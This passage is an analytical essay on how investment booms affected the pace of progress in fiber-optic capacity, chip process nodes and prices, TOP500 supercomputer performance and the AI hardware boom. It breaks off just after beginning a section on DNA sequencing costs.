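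*Optical fiber transport systems and networks* (Joindot and Gosselin, 2008) still described the WDM systems of the day as carrying 10 Gb/s per channel, a rate that had been on the market since the late 1990s. Five years later, companies could buy 20 times as much capacity in the same slot, an increase of about 1.8-fold a year, close to the pace of the boom. This figure somewhat overstates the gain from coherent detection, because it compares typical equipment in 2008 with the best available in 2013, and a few 40 Gb/s systems came in between. Measured from the best system of 2009, growth was 58% a year, much faster than in the years just before but slower than the boom's annual doubling.

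Demand for optical networking equipment recovered before growth in channel rates did, which suggests that a shortage of money was not the main constraint. If it had been, growth should have recovered along with demand, using methods that engineers already knew. Network Computing's *Optical Networking Surges* reported that the equipment market had reached $7.6 billion in 2003 and that analysts expected it to double by 2009, as older long-distance systems filled up. By about 2005, according to Winzer, the slow growth of optical channel rates was holding back the routers that direct internet traffic. Yet most new systems still ran at 10 Gb/s per channel, and rates did not jump until the chips were ready.

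It also came without another surge in spending. *WDM optical spending up 8% year-over-year* (2014) puts the 100 Gb/s market at about $2 billion in 2013, roughly 20% of all WDM spending, which implies a total of about $10 billion. This is the best evidence that spending alone had not determined the pace of progress.

Still, the crash may have delayed the new technology. The chips that made coherent detection practical depended on general progress in semiconductors, but they also had to be designed for the purpose, and telecom companies with larger research budgets might have done that a few years sooner. The crash probably explains much of the slow growth from 2001 to about 2004, when carriers had no use for more capacity, and the lack of practical coherent detection explains most of the rest. The doubling would have stopped at around the same time even if investors had kept funding the industry.

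Industry charts don't always show this pattern. Gazettabyte (2012) reports a talk by Kim Roberts of the equipment maker Ciena, who described growth as gradual from 1995 to 2006 and rapid after that, so the boom seems to be missing. His chart plots how much data fits in each hertz, so it doesn't count the wavelengths that engineers added in the 1990s to fill the band.

Roberts also correctly predicted that commercial systems would struggle to get far beyond 5 bits per second per hertz. The 800 Gb/s signals in the table take up exactly twice the spectrum of the 400 Gb/s ones, so they need fewer lasers for the same amount of data but do not add capacity to the fiber. Between 2013 and 2024, the capacity of a full C-band grew by only about a third, or under 3% a year. Shannon's limit does explain this second slowdown. Demand kept growing, and coherent detection had already used most of the room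 left below the limit.

### The outcome depends on the baseline

The gain in capacity per fiber clearly survived the crash, but how it compares with the pre-boom trend depends on the starting year. Capacity grew by an average of 38% a year from 1977, when the first commercial systems appeared, to 1996, but by only 19% a year from 1986 to 1996.

| Year | Lead over the 1977–1996 trend | Lead over the 1986–1996 trend |
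|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| 2009 | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 2016 | 5.7 times | 101 times |

Measured against the longer trend, the boom's lead had shrunk by more than half by 2009, as it would if the boom had pulled progress forward. Coherent detection then restored the lead, so comparing only 2000 and 2016 would show an almost perfect level shift. Measured against the shorter trend, the lead keeps widening, which looks like a rate change.

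The longer trend seems the better guide, because the 1986 system already used two wavelengths and was unusually advanced for its time. On that basis, the boom quickly used up the unused wavelengths and growth then slowed, which is roughly how a pull-forward works. The later recovery had a separate technical cause. Whichever trend is used, the table is not good evidence that the boom made progress permanently faster, and growth in the C-band has since fallen far below both.

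### Cheap bandwidth and idle fiber

The price of bandwidth fell steeply, from about $1,200 a month in 1998 to $120 in 2003 and $5 in 2010, by industry estimates. These are the prices American networks paid for each megabit per second of transit, the service that connects a network to the rest of the internet. Some of the early fall reflects the glut rather than better technology, because sellers who had bought fiber networks cheaply out of bankruptcy could afford to charge very little. But the price kept falling by about 37% a year after 2003, the same rate as before, even as the old systems filled up. Cheaper equipment must have caused much of this later decline, including cheaper routers, which were improving separately.

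Lenders and shareholders lost a great deal of money, but the fiber stayed in the ground. Winzer notes that operators have removed a negligible amount since the 1970s. Operators also kept laying more. The installed total grew about 30% a year before 2000 and 15% a year afterwards, passing 3 billion kilometres by 2016, though much of the recent construction was for mobile networks in China.

Idle fiber was also easy to upgrade. An operator could raise a well-designed route from 10 Gb/s per wavelength to 100 Gb/s by replacing the equipment at each end, while keeping the cable, amplifiers and optical switches. Winzer estimates that laying a new 1,000 km cable costs more than the WDM system that runs on it, so an unused fiber was still valuable ten years later. A Saturn V, by contrast, could not be stored for a decade and then flown with newer engines. The boom's investors had in effect paid for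 a network that other companies would later use with better technology.

### Fiber near its limit

By around 2024, ordinary growth in demand was enough to threaten to use up the capacity of even well-equipped routes. Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change* quotes an engineer's estimate that traffic growing 30% a year would fill both the C-band and the neighbouring L-band of a single fiber within two or three years. That suggests fibers on the busiest routes would be full by 2026 or 2027. Companies that connect large AI data centers are adding to the demand for fiber.

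Engineers can still widen the range of wavelengths that amplifiers cover. *Ultrawideband Systems and Networks* explains that the industry has stayed in the C- and L-bands because glass loses the least light there and erbium amplifiers work well. Winzer thinks that using every suitable band might raise capacity about fivefold at most, and at a higher cost per bit. Growth of 30% a year would use up a fivefold increase in just over six years.

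After that, the only way to carry more data is to use more paths, either in separate fibers or in new fibers with several cores. Adding a second identical system doubles both capacity and cost. Engineers hope to lower the cost per path by sharing lasers, amplifiers and chips among the paths, and they have already sent data through multi-core fibers in the laboratory. Until those savings are large, a route's capacity will grow about as fast as spending on it.

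## Semiconductor booms and the faster chip generations of the late 1990s

The crash that stopped orders for fiber-optic equipment hit chipmakers too. Worldwide chip sales fell from $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. But chipmakers kept introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology about every two years, a pace they had reached only in the 1990s and held until 2014. This makes semiconductors a better candidate for a lasting change in the pace of progress than rockets, radar, aircraft or fiber, though it is much less clear that a spending surge caused the change.

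### Nodes and Moore's law

Chipmakers use light to print patterns of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, onto discs of silicon called wafers. A process node is one generation of this technology. Traditionally, each new node made the smallest printable feature 30% narrower, which roughly halved the area of a transistor, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5.

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Moore's law is about quantity, but Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, connects it to cost:

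$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{transistor}} = \frac{\text{processing cost}}{\text{area of good silicon}} \times \frac{\text{area}}{\text{transistor}} .$$

If the cost of processing a square millimetre stays constant and a new node arrives every $T$ years, cost per transistor falls by a fraction $1 - 2^{-1/T}$ each year. That is 21% a year with three-year nodes and 29% with two-year nodes. By the end of the 19 years from 1995 to 2014, the faster pace gives nine times as many transistors per dollar as the slower one.

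Processing costs rose with each node, and every so often manufacturers brought them back down by switching to larger wafers. The last switch, to 300 mm wafers, came around 2002. The industry expected to move to 450 mm about ten years later but never did.

### When the pace changed

By 1992, when the American industry drew up its first technology roadmap, chip generations had been three years long since the 1960s, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). A roadmap sets out how small chip features should be by each date and which problems engineers have to solve to get there. Flamm's dates for Intel's first product in each generation show that the pace picked up and later slowed.

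| Node, nanometres | Intel's first product | Years since previous node |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | Spring 1995 | |
| 250 | Summer 1997 | 2.25 |
| 180 | Spring 1999 | 1.75 |
| 130 | Early 2001 | 1.75 |
| 90 | Early 2004 | 3 |
| 65 | Early 2006 | 2 |
| 45 | Late 2007 | 1.75 |
| 32 | Early 2010 | 2.25 |
| 22 | Spring 2012 | 2.25 |
| 14 | Summer 2014 | 2.25 |
| 10 | Late 2019 | 5.25 |

The three-year gap after 2001 looks like an effect of the crash, but I would not put much weight on it because Flamm elsewhere dates Intel's first 130-nanometre product to 2002, which would make the gap two years.

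Intel's record is also slightly misleading for the 1990s, because the company was catching up. It left the memory business in 1985, and by 1991 it was three years behind memory makers in adopting new nodes. It caught up in 1997 by moving to a new node every two years while they still took three. But the frontier also sped up. Until 1993, the industry's first volume production of a new node came every three years on average, and from 1993 to 2005 it came every two. The roadmap first dated the change to 1995 and later to 1998. Any date from 1993 to 1998 seems defensible.

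### Did the money come first?

The sales figures below come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the other two columns come from Intel's annual reports. All are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | World chip sales | Intel's research and development | Intel's capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 144 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 1996 | 132 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 1997 | 137 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
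| 1998 | 126 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1999 | 149 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 204 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 2001 | 139 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 2002 | 141 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The boom of 1999 and 2000 came too late to have started the faster pace. Intel's capital expenditure hardly grew between 1995 and 1999, then doubled in 2000, after the company had brought out two nodes on the shorter cycle.

An earlier boom is a more plausible cause. World chip sales more than doubled between 1992 and 1995, which gave manufacturers the money and a reason to invest. If the pace changed in 1993 or 1995, it did so during that boom, but if the roadmap's later date of 1998 is right, the change came at the bottom of a slump. The dates are too imprecise to show whether the boom came first. Research spending is a better candidate than factory building, since Intel's research budget more than doubled while its capital expenditure was flat, though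 its revenue was also growing quickly.

Flamm gives most of the credit to coordination. SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored the roadmap in the early 1990s to speed up new nodes and help American chipmakers compete. A node needs new optics, materials, factory equipment and design software, all ready at once, so a lens maker gains nothing by finishing early if the chemicals aren't ready. A shared date solves that problem. Flamm later consulted for SEMATECH, which may bias him in its favor.

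The move to deep-ultraviolet light, which prints finer patterns, also helped speed up chip generations. At a symposium published as the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Randall Isaac of IBM said the move had been much easier than many in the industry expected. He thought the resulting surge was probably unsustainable. Later kinds of light were harder to use, as he predicted, but the two-year pace lasted for more than another decade.

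### Prices fell faster than nodes can explain

Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, noted that chip prices began falling much faster in 1994 and 1995. He traced this to the switch from a three-year to a two-year product cycle, which he attributed to stiffer competition. He warned that the faster decline could be temporary and said that no existing model of the chip market explained it.

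He puts the fall in the price of microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, at more than 90% a year. That is probably a logarithmic rate, equivalent to an ordinary fall of about 60%. In other price indices, prices fell 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, 63% from 1994 to 2001 and about 40% from 2001 to 2004. Statistical tests show structural breaks, dates when a trend's level or slope changes, in 1994 and 2001. The evidence for memory chips is similar but weaker, because their prices swing so much.

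Shorter intervals between nodes alone would have raised the yearly fall in price from 21% to 29%, so most of the acceleration must have come from elsewhere. Part of it came from changes in the markup of price over cost. Price per transistor is cost per transistor multiplied by this markup, so prices can fall faster than costs when the markup shrinks. Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, raised its markup in the first half of the 1990s and then had to cut it as new factories flooded the market with chips. That swing accounts for most of the acceleration in memory price declines. Micron's costs also fell faster, at almost twice the earlier rate.

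The acceleration in microprocessors is harder to explain, since price per transistor accounts for only about a quarter of it. The rest presumably reflects better designs, such as more memory on the chip, and buyers who cared more about speed once they were using the internet. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially in the 1990s, and that most of the remaining price fall came from better new chips. Intel's company-wide margin was fairly stable in the second half of the decade, so the importance of markups depends on whether one uses microprocessor or company-wide figures.

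After 2001 this distortion reversed. Price declines slowed, partly because markups recovered from the crash. But the production cost per transistor of Intel's leading chips, excluding research, fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. The faster pace continued for more than a decade after the crash, although prices alone would suggest that it ended then.

### Was the later slowdown real?

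The official American price index for microprocessors fell by only 6% a year between 2009 and 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimate that prices actually fell by 42% a year, which would mean the decline had hardly slowed since the early 2000s.

The argument starts from a change in how Intel set its list prices. Within a year of launch, Intel had cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 or 2001, but only about a fifth of those it introduced after 2009. The official index follows individual models over time. If Intel launches a chip that is 30% faster than an old one at the same price, and leaves the old one's price alone, the index doesn't move because no model has become cheaper, even though buyers get more for their money.

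Byrne and his co-authors instead used a hedonic index, which uses regression to estimate how a chip's price depends on its quality and then tracks the price at a fixed level of quality. They measured quality by scores on standard test programs and used only prices from each chip's first year on sale.

Flamm also built a hedonic index, but he used technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of processor cores and power use. By his index, prices fell about 50% a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, 35% from 2006 to 2009 and only 3.5% from late 2010 to mid-2014. He argues that test scores are not enough, because characteristics affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs. In a simulation where the price truly fell by $10, a regression that used speed alone estimated a fall of $75. He also cites Sawyer and So, who reproduced the rapid decline with test scores but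 found a much smaller one when they added chip characteristics. Chips tend to sell in their largest volumes after the first year, so first-year prices give a lot of weight to chips that few people were buying yet.

These are serious objections, but Flamm's index also has a weakness. It gives each chip design a separate baseline price, so when a better design arrives at an unchanged price, the improvement goes into the baseline and doesn't count as a price fall. His index therefore stays close to one that only follows individual models, the method Byrne and colleagues had good reason to distrust.

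The fall in the price of chip performance can be estimated roughly without a regression. Byrne and his co-authors report that the average list price of newly introduced chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and that performance rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Dividing 0.89 by 1.29 gives 0.69, a fall of about 31% a year in the price of performance. The periods don't match exactly, and buyers don't always pay list price. Still, the official 6% looks much too low, and 42% may be somewhat high.

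Chip performance rose 60% a year in the 1990s, about twice as fast as it did later. Around 2004, designers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chip, so they added processor cores instead, which much software could not use well. New chip generations kept arriving on schedule for another ten years, so a steady schedule does not guarantee steady gains for users.

The case for a real slowdown is stronger outside microprocessors and after about 2012. Korean export prices for DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose 2% a year until 2016. By then three companies controlled most of that market, so higher markups may again explain part of the change. But chip designers who rent other companies' factories complained that transistors were no longer getting cheaper at the 20-nanometre node, and Nvidia and AMD skipped it for their graphics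 chips. Intel insisted that its own costs were still falling quickly. Its 2015 cost forecast for 10-nanometre transistors implied a fall of 21% a year if the node arrived in 2017 as planned. Flamm points out that the node's two-year delay alone reduces this to under 10%.

### The research behind a steady trend

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers and dividing it by the wages of skilled workers. This measure of research effort grew by about 7% a year while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed roughly constant, so each researcher's contribution to that growth halved about every ten years.

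Some of that spending went into designing new products, which does nothing to shrink transistors, so the figure of 18 may be too high, but only an enormous error would change the conclusion. Progress can look steady on a logarithmic chart even when the spending needed to sustain it is rising. If the industry had frozen its research budget in 1975, the doubling would presumably have slowed long before chips reached physical limits. Moore's law therefore depended on spending that grew steadily over decades, rather than on a surge.

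### Why the crash did not stop the nodes

In 2001 Intel's revenue fell by about a fifth, but it cut research spending by only 3% and spent more on factories and equipment than ever before. The rest of the industry cut back. Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment fell from about $48 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2002, according to the trade association SEMI. Most of that equipment adds capacity, so buying less of it means fewer factories make the new generation of chips. It need not delay the first of those factories, which depends on research that began years earlier.

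Competition made it risky to wait. A chipmaker that skipped a node to save money would come out of the slump selling slower, more expensive chips than its rivals. The roadmap showed when rivals would probably be ready, and suppliers were working to the same dates. At the National Research Council's symposium, Flamm called Moore's law something of a "self-fulfilling prophecy." The chip industry also had many buyers. NASA's early orders for Apollo had helped it get started, but by 2001 no single customer could end it by losing interest.

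The pace of new chip generations eventually slowed while the market was growing. World chip sales rose from $336 billion in 2014 to $469 billion in 2018, when Intel was stuck at 14 nanometres. The two-year cycle had also continued through an earlier collapse in orders, which suggests that technical difficulty mattered more than the state of the market.

Rising costs have since weakened the protection that competition gave against delays. A set of masks, the stencils for printing one chip design, cost up to $700,000 at 130 nanometres and at least $10 million at 14. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next node, which left only Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC at the leading edge for processors. Intel and others had reportedly left the international roadmap around 2012. Because only three companies remain and they share no timetable, a slump could delay new nodes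 more easily now than in 2001.

### The AI boom so far

Demand for AI chips has set off another investment boom. World chip sales rose by about a quarter in 2025, to roughly $790 billion. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, raised its capital spending from about $30 billion in 2024 to $41 billion in 2025. As of January 2026, it planned to spend $52 to $56 billion that year.

Memory has become scarce. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips, and Micron estimates that it takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory of the same capacity. Each wafer that manufacturers switch to it therefore reduces the total amount of memory they produce. By October 2025 the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix had customers for all the memory it could make in 2026. Samsung reportedly raised some prices by as much as 60% between September and November 2025, and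 in December Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand. The price of a bit has thus risen even though the technology for making it has, if anything, improved. This is a much larger version of the distortion in the 1990s data.

New nodes show no sign of arriving faster. TSMC began volume production at 5 nanometres in 2020, 3 nanometres at the end of 2022 and 2 nanometres at the end of 2025, and it plans the next full step, A14, for 2028 (these names no longer describe the size of anything on the chip). The gaps between nodes are close to the three-year cycle of the 1980s, and each step now achieves less. TSMC expects a typical chip to fit about 15% more transistors into the same area at 2 nanometres than at 3, whereas a new node once doubled the number. A16, an intermediate version planned for late 2026, adds at most another 10%.

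Nvidia now aims to release new AI processors every year instead of every two, but that doesn't mean new process nodes are arriving faster. Its Blackwell chips of 2024 used a refined version of the process behind the Hopper chips of 2022, so most of the improvement came from larger packages and better design. The boom may still affect later nodes. Companies usually start work on a node several years before production, so research funded by AI sales since 2023 would have little effect on node dates before the end of the decade.

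## Government supercomputers and the TOP500 slowdown

Chipmakers kept up their two-year cycle long after the crash of 2001. A supercomputer is thousands of chips wired together to work on one problem, so its speed also depends on how many chips the buyer puts in. That number rose quickly until 2008 and then almost stopped rising. Supercomputers have improved much more slowly since then, although processors kept improving at the same rate for years.

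### What the list measures

Every June and November since 1993, a small group of researchers has published the TOP500, a ranking of the 500 fastest computers whose owners submit a result. The test is Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits. The score is the number of arithmetic operations per second, or flops. A teraflop is a trillion flops, a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

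*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains that the number of operations is calculated from a fixed formula. An algorithm that needs fewer steps therefore gets no credit, and the list tracks only hardware. It measures scale, since anyone can move up it by buying a bigger machine.

Linpack gives flattering results because it makes few demands on memory. On a harsher benchmark, also reported in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), China's LineShine, the current No. 1, runs at 1% of its Linpack speed. The Linpack trend still seems sound, though. Strohmaier and his co-authors compared the No. 1 machines with winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, which goes each year to an outstanding scientific calculation. The winning calculations ran at about half the top machine's Linpack speed, and from 1993 to 2014 the two series grew by factors of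 1.85 and 1.89 a year.

### Who paid for the top machines

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in September 1992. In fiscal 1996, the Department of Energy (DOE) began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to check by simulation that the country's ageing warheads still worked. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, put the expected cost through 2004 at $5.2 billion. DOE requested $692 million for fiscal 2000, more than double its original estimate for that year. From 1994 to 1997, it spent about $826 million on buying and running all its supercomputers, according to GAO's *Department of Energy*. The fiscal 2000 request was more than three times the yearly average for that period, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because ASCI's budget also covered software.

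ASCI Red passed 1 teraflop in 1997, and ASCI White reached 7.2 in 2001. Japan's Earth Simulator, a climate-modelling machine, overtook them in June 2002 at 35.9 teraflops. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* gives its cost as 60 billion yen. The Taipei Times (2002) quotes an executive of the manufacturer's American subsidiary, who put government spending at $350 to $400 million over five years. The Earth Simulator was five times as fast as ASCI White, a gain that usually takes No. 1 machines about two and a half years. An American machine, BlueGene/L, took the lead in November 2004, almost exactly two and a half years after the Earth Simulator did, so Japan seems to have brought forward a small amount of later progress.

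China first led the list in 2010 with Tianhe-1A, then with Tianhe-2 in 2013 and Sunway TaihuLight in 2016. Data Center Dynamics reported that TaihuLight cost 1.8 billion yuan, including the building, research and software, and that the national government, Jiangsu province and the city of Wuxi shared the cost.

The United States responded with the Exascale Computing Project, which spent about $1.8 billion over seven years on software and on research by chip and computer makers. DOE bought the machines separately.

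| Machine | First ranked No. 1 | Linpack speed then, petaflops | Approximate cost, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White | 2000 | 0.005 | 110 |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 0.036 | 350–400 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 2016 | 93 | 270 |
| Frontier | 2022 | 1,102 | 600 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 1,742 | 600 |

These costs cover different things and aren't adjusted for inflation, but from ASCI White to El Capitan the price of the top machine rose by about 7% a year while its speed rose by 70% a year. Governments did spend more on the top machines, but most of the increase in speed came from better performance per dollar.

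### Fewer extra processors

Strohmaier and his co-authors split the growth of the whole list differently, into growth in the number of processors per system and growth in the performance of each processor. A processor here means a whole chip package, however many cores (separate computing units) it contains. Multiplying the two growth factors should give the growth in system performance, as in the identity for spending and efficiency.

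| Period | Processors per system | Performance per processor | Product | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2008 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| After 2008 | 1.07 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

The measured figure after 2008 is for the last-ranked system, whose performance growth slowed first. Growth in the list's average performance slowed similarly from 2013. Performance per processor grew at the same rate throughout, so the slowdown came from slower growth in the number of processors per system. On a logarithmic scale, adding processors accounted for about 40% of the earlier growth rate but only about 15% of the later one.

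Performance that grows 1.91 times a year increases about 1,200-fold over 11 years, compared with about 120-fold at 1.55 times a year. Strohmaier et al. round these figures to 1,000 and 100.

The processor counts come from new systems without accelerators (such as graphics chips) or other special processors. After 2008 many of the largest machines used accelerators, so the decomposition describes ordinary systems better than record-breaking ones.

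More importantly, the number of processors in a system is an imperfect measure of spending. Before 2008, buyers were moving from specialised supercomputers to clusters of mass-market processors, which gave them more processors for the same money. Some of the growth in system size therefore came from cheaper parts. Because buyers could make that switch only once, growth could have slowed even if budgets had kept growing as before.

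The expansion left a lasting gain, whatever its cause. Strohmaier and his co-authors put Moore's law at a factor of 1.59 a year, so growth by a factor of 1.91 a year from 1993 to 2008 raised performance to roughly 15 times what Moore's law alone would have given. The last-ranked system's performance then grew at almost the same rate as Moore's law until at least 2015. The expansion therefore produced a one-time rise in performance relative to Moore's law, which owners can maintain only if they keep buying large machines.

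### The end of Dennard scaling

In 2019 Strohmaier offered a physical explanation, which The Next Platform (2019) reported. Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors can switch faster without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to $CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. Shrinking every dimension by a factor $k$ divides $C$ and $V$ by $k$ and lets the clock run $k$ times as fast, so the power becomes

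$$\frac{C}{k}\cdot\frac{V^2}{k^2}\cdot kf = \frac{CV^2f}{k^2}.$$

Since $k^2$ times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip uses no more power than before. This scaling stopped working between about 2005 and 2007, because transistors had become so small that they leaked current. The leakage caused overheating, which halted the rise in clock speeds.

The 2015 article's decomposition found no slowdown in processors, yet four years later one of its authors blamed processors for the slowdown. The two accounts can both be right because the decomposition used Linpack scores, while the later explanation concerns companies' own programs. Linpack divides easily among the extra cores that chipmakers added once clock speeds stalled, so its score per processor kept rising at the old rate. A company whose own programs could not use those cores well had less reason to replace an old machine,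 or might spend part of the budget on something else and buy a smaller system.

So the end of Dennard scaling could have reduced growth in system size by changing buyers' decisions, while Linpack performance per processor kept growing at the same rate. This would also explain why the bottom of the list, where companies own most of the machines, slowed in June 2008, while the total didn't slow until June 2013. Government centres have fairly steady yearly budgets, and Strohmaier thinks that when they were disappointed with processors, they saved for an extra year or two and bought a bigger machine. The average age of a system on the list rose from 7.6 months to more than 15.

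The highest power draw of any machine on the TOP500 list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to nearly 18 in 2017 (Feldman, 2017, *TOP500 Meanderings*). Once a machine uses all the power its building can supply, the owner has to build a new one or wait for more efficient chips.

Strohmaier's explanation is plausible, but he inferred the buyers' motives from the curves. He called June 2008 a "real clean break", which is odd for a physical limit that had set in gradually over the previous few years. A recession fits that date better, but it can't explain why growth was still slow a decade later. Perhaps the recession started the slowdown and the end of Dennard scaling kept it going. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* adds that publicity about exascale machines led some buyers to delay spending until the new technology had proved itself. That could account for a few slow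 years, but hardly for the whole period since 2008.

### The list since 2018

The list has since slowed further. *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) gives the starting point below, and the later figures come from successive editions.

| List | All 500 systems, exaflops | No. 1, petaflops | No. 500, petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 1.21 | 122 | 0.72 |
| November 2020 | 2.43 | 442 | 1.32 |
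| June 2024 | 8.21 | 1,206 | 2.13 |
| November 2025 | 14.99 | 1,809 | 2.57 |
| June 2026 | 18.74 | 2,198 | 2.66 |
| November 2026 | 19.57 | 2,198 | 2.86 |
| Growth factor per year since June 2018 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.18 |

Total performance grows 39% a year, or about 38-fold in 11 years. Performance at the bottom of the list has grown only 18% a year, which would give about a sixfold gain over the same period. Performance has therefore become concentrated in a few machines. The ten fastest systems held 37% of the total in June 2018 and hold half of it now.

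Even at the top, much of the growth in speed has come from using more electricity. Summit, the No. 1 system in June 2018, drew 8.8 megawatts, and LineShine draws 42.2, or 4.8 times as much. Speed per watt rose 3.7-fold. El Capitan is more efficient than LineShine, and between Summit and El Capitan, efficiency contributed slightly more than power to the increase in speed.

The November 2026 list has only 27 new systems, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". Until 2012, a typical list had about 190. No system in the top ten changed, and total performance rose just 4.4% from June.

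The TOP500's editors blame the AI boom for the slowdown, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Large technology companies are buying so many processors and so much memory that other customers struggle to get them. Tom's Hardware likewise concludes in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) that most new hardware goes to AI data centers and never appears on the list.

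The shortage probably explains much of the latest drop, but turnover had been falling for years. TOP500 (2020) reported that the November 2020 list, published two years before ChatGPT came out, had the fewest new entries up to that time. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) described waning interest among the people who submit results, which would reduce turnover on the list even if progress in computing had not slowed.

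China's withdrawal is the clearest case. It had about 205 systems on the list in June 2018, or 41%. It now has 18, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that China has several known exascale-class machines that it has not entered. Each missing machine lets a slower one onto the list, so the 18% growth of the last-ranked system is at least partly an effect of which machines are entered.

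### Did the trend end or move?

In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the largest power capacity was Summit, a 13-megawatt government machine. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* later listed Colossus, a 280-megawatt machine owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest. According to Epoch AI, five American technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

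Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. At the H100's peak 64-bit speed of 67 teraflops, that would be about 1,000 exaflops, or some fifty times the TOP500 total. The true 64-bit figure must be much lower, because newer chips count as several H100s each based on their speed at less precise arithmetic. AI models can use 16-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and chip designers have favored these at the expense of 64-bit performance. In a SoftBank test, a system built from Nvidia's newer B200 chips ran 24 times faster on a mixed-precision version of Linpack than on the standard one. El Capitan ran 9.6 times faster, and LineShine 3.6 times.

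For scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic, growth in supercomputer performance slowed in 2008 and has not recovered. Climate modellers can use some of the new AI hardware with suitable mathematical methods, but not at its advertised speed.

The largest computers began growing rapidly again when companies with more money than any national laboratory started building them. Performance per processor has grown at roughly similar rates in TOP500 systems (1.45 times a year) and in the AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied (1.6 times), although lower precision and more expensive chips raise the AI figure. Growth in the number of processors has varied far more. It was 1.29 times a year in TOP500 systems before 2008, 1.07 times afterward, and 1.6 times in AI supercomputers.

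Governments are now buying AI machines too. Lux, which entered the November list in 14th place, is the first of two supercomputers in a $1 billion deal between DOE and the chipmaker AMD. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives Lux's 64-bit speed as 317 petaflops. Its peak speed is 63 times as high in the 8-bit arithmetic that it will use to train AI models.

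## The fall in DNA sequencing cost after 2007

Growth in supercomputer speed slowed when buyers stopped adding so many processors, but DNA sequencing improved fastest when the US agency that paid for much of it was spending less. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell more than 900-fold between October 2007 and October 2011.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and sequencing means reading their order. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. The usual source for sequencing costs is the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which collected figures from the sequencing centers it funded. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, includes the whole series, which ends in May 2022.

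| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost per genome at the end | Growth factor of sequence per dollar | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 1.53 | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 5.5 | 82% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 1.29 | 22% |

NHGRI's charts compare the cost with Moore's law, which corresponds to a growth factor of 1.41. The cost of sequencing fell slightly faster than that before 2007 and has fallen more slowly since 2011.

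### From single fragments to millions at once

Until 2007 the centers used a method Fred Sanger developed in the 1970s. The machine copies a DNA fragment many times, and each copy stops at a random point, where a dye marks the last base. The copies travel through a thin tube, or capillary, which sorts them by length, so the colors pass a detector in the order of the bases. Each capillary reads one fragment of 500 to 600 bases at a time, so a center has to run more capillaries to read more DNA.

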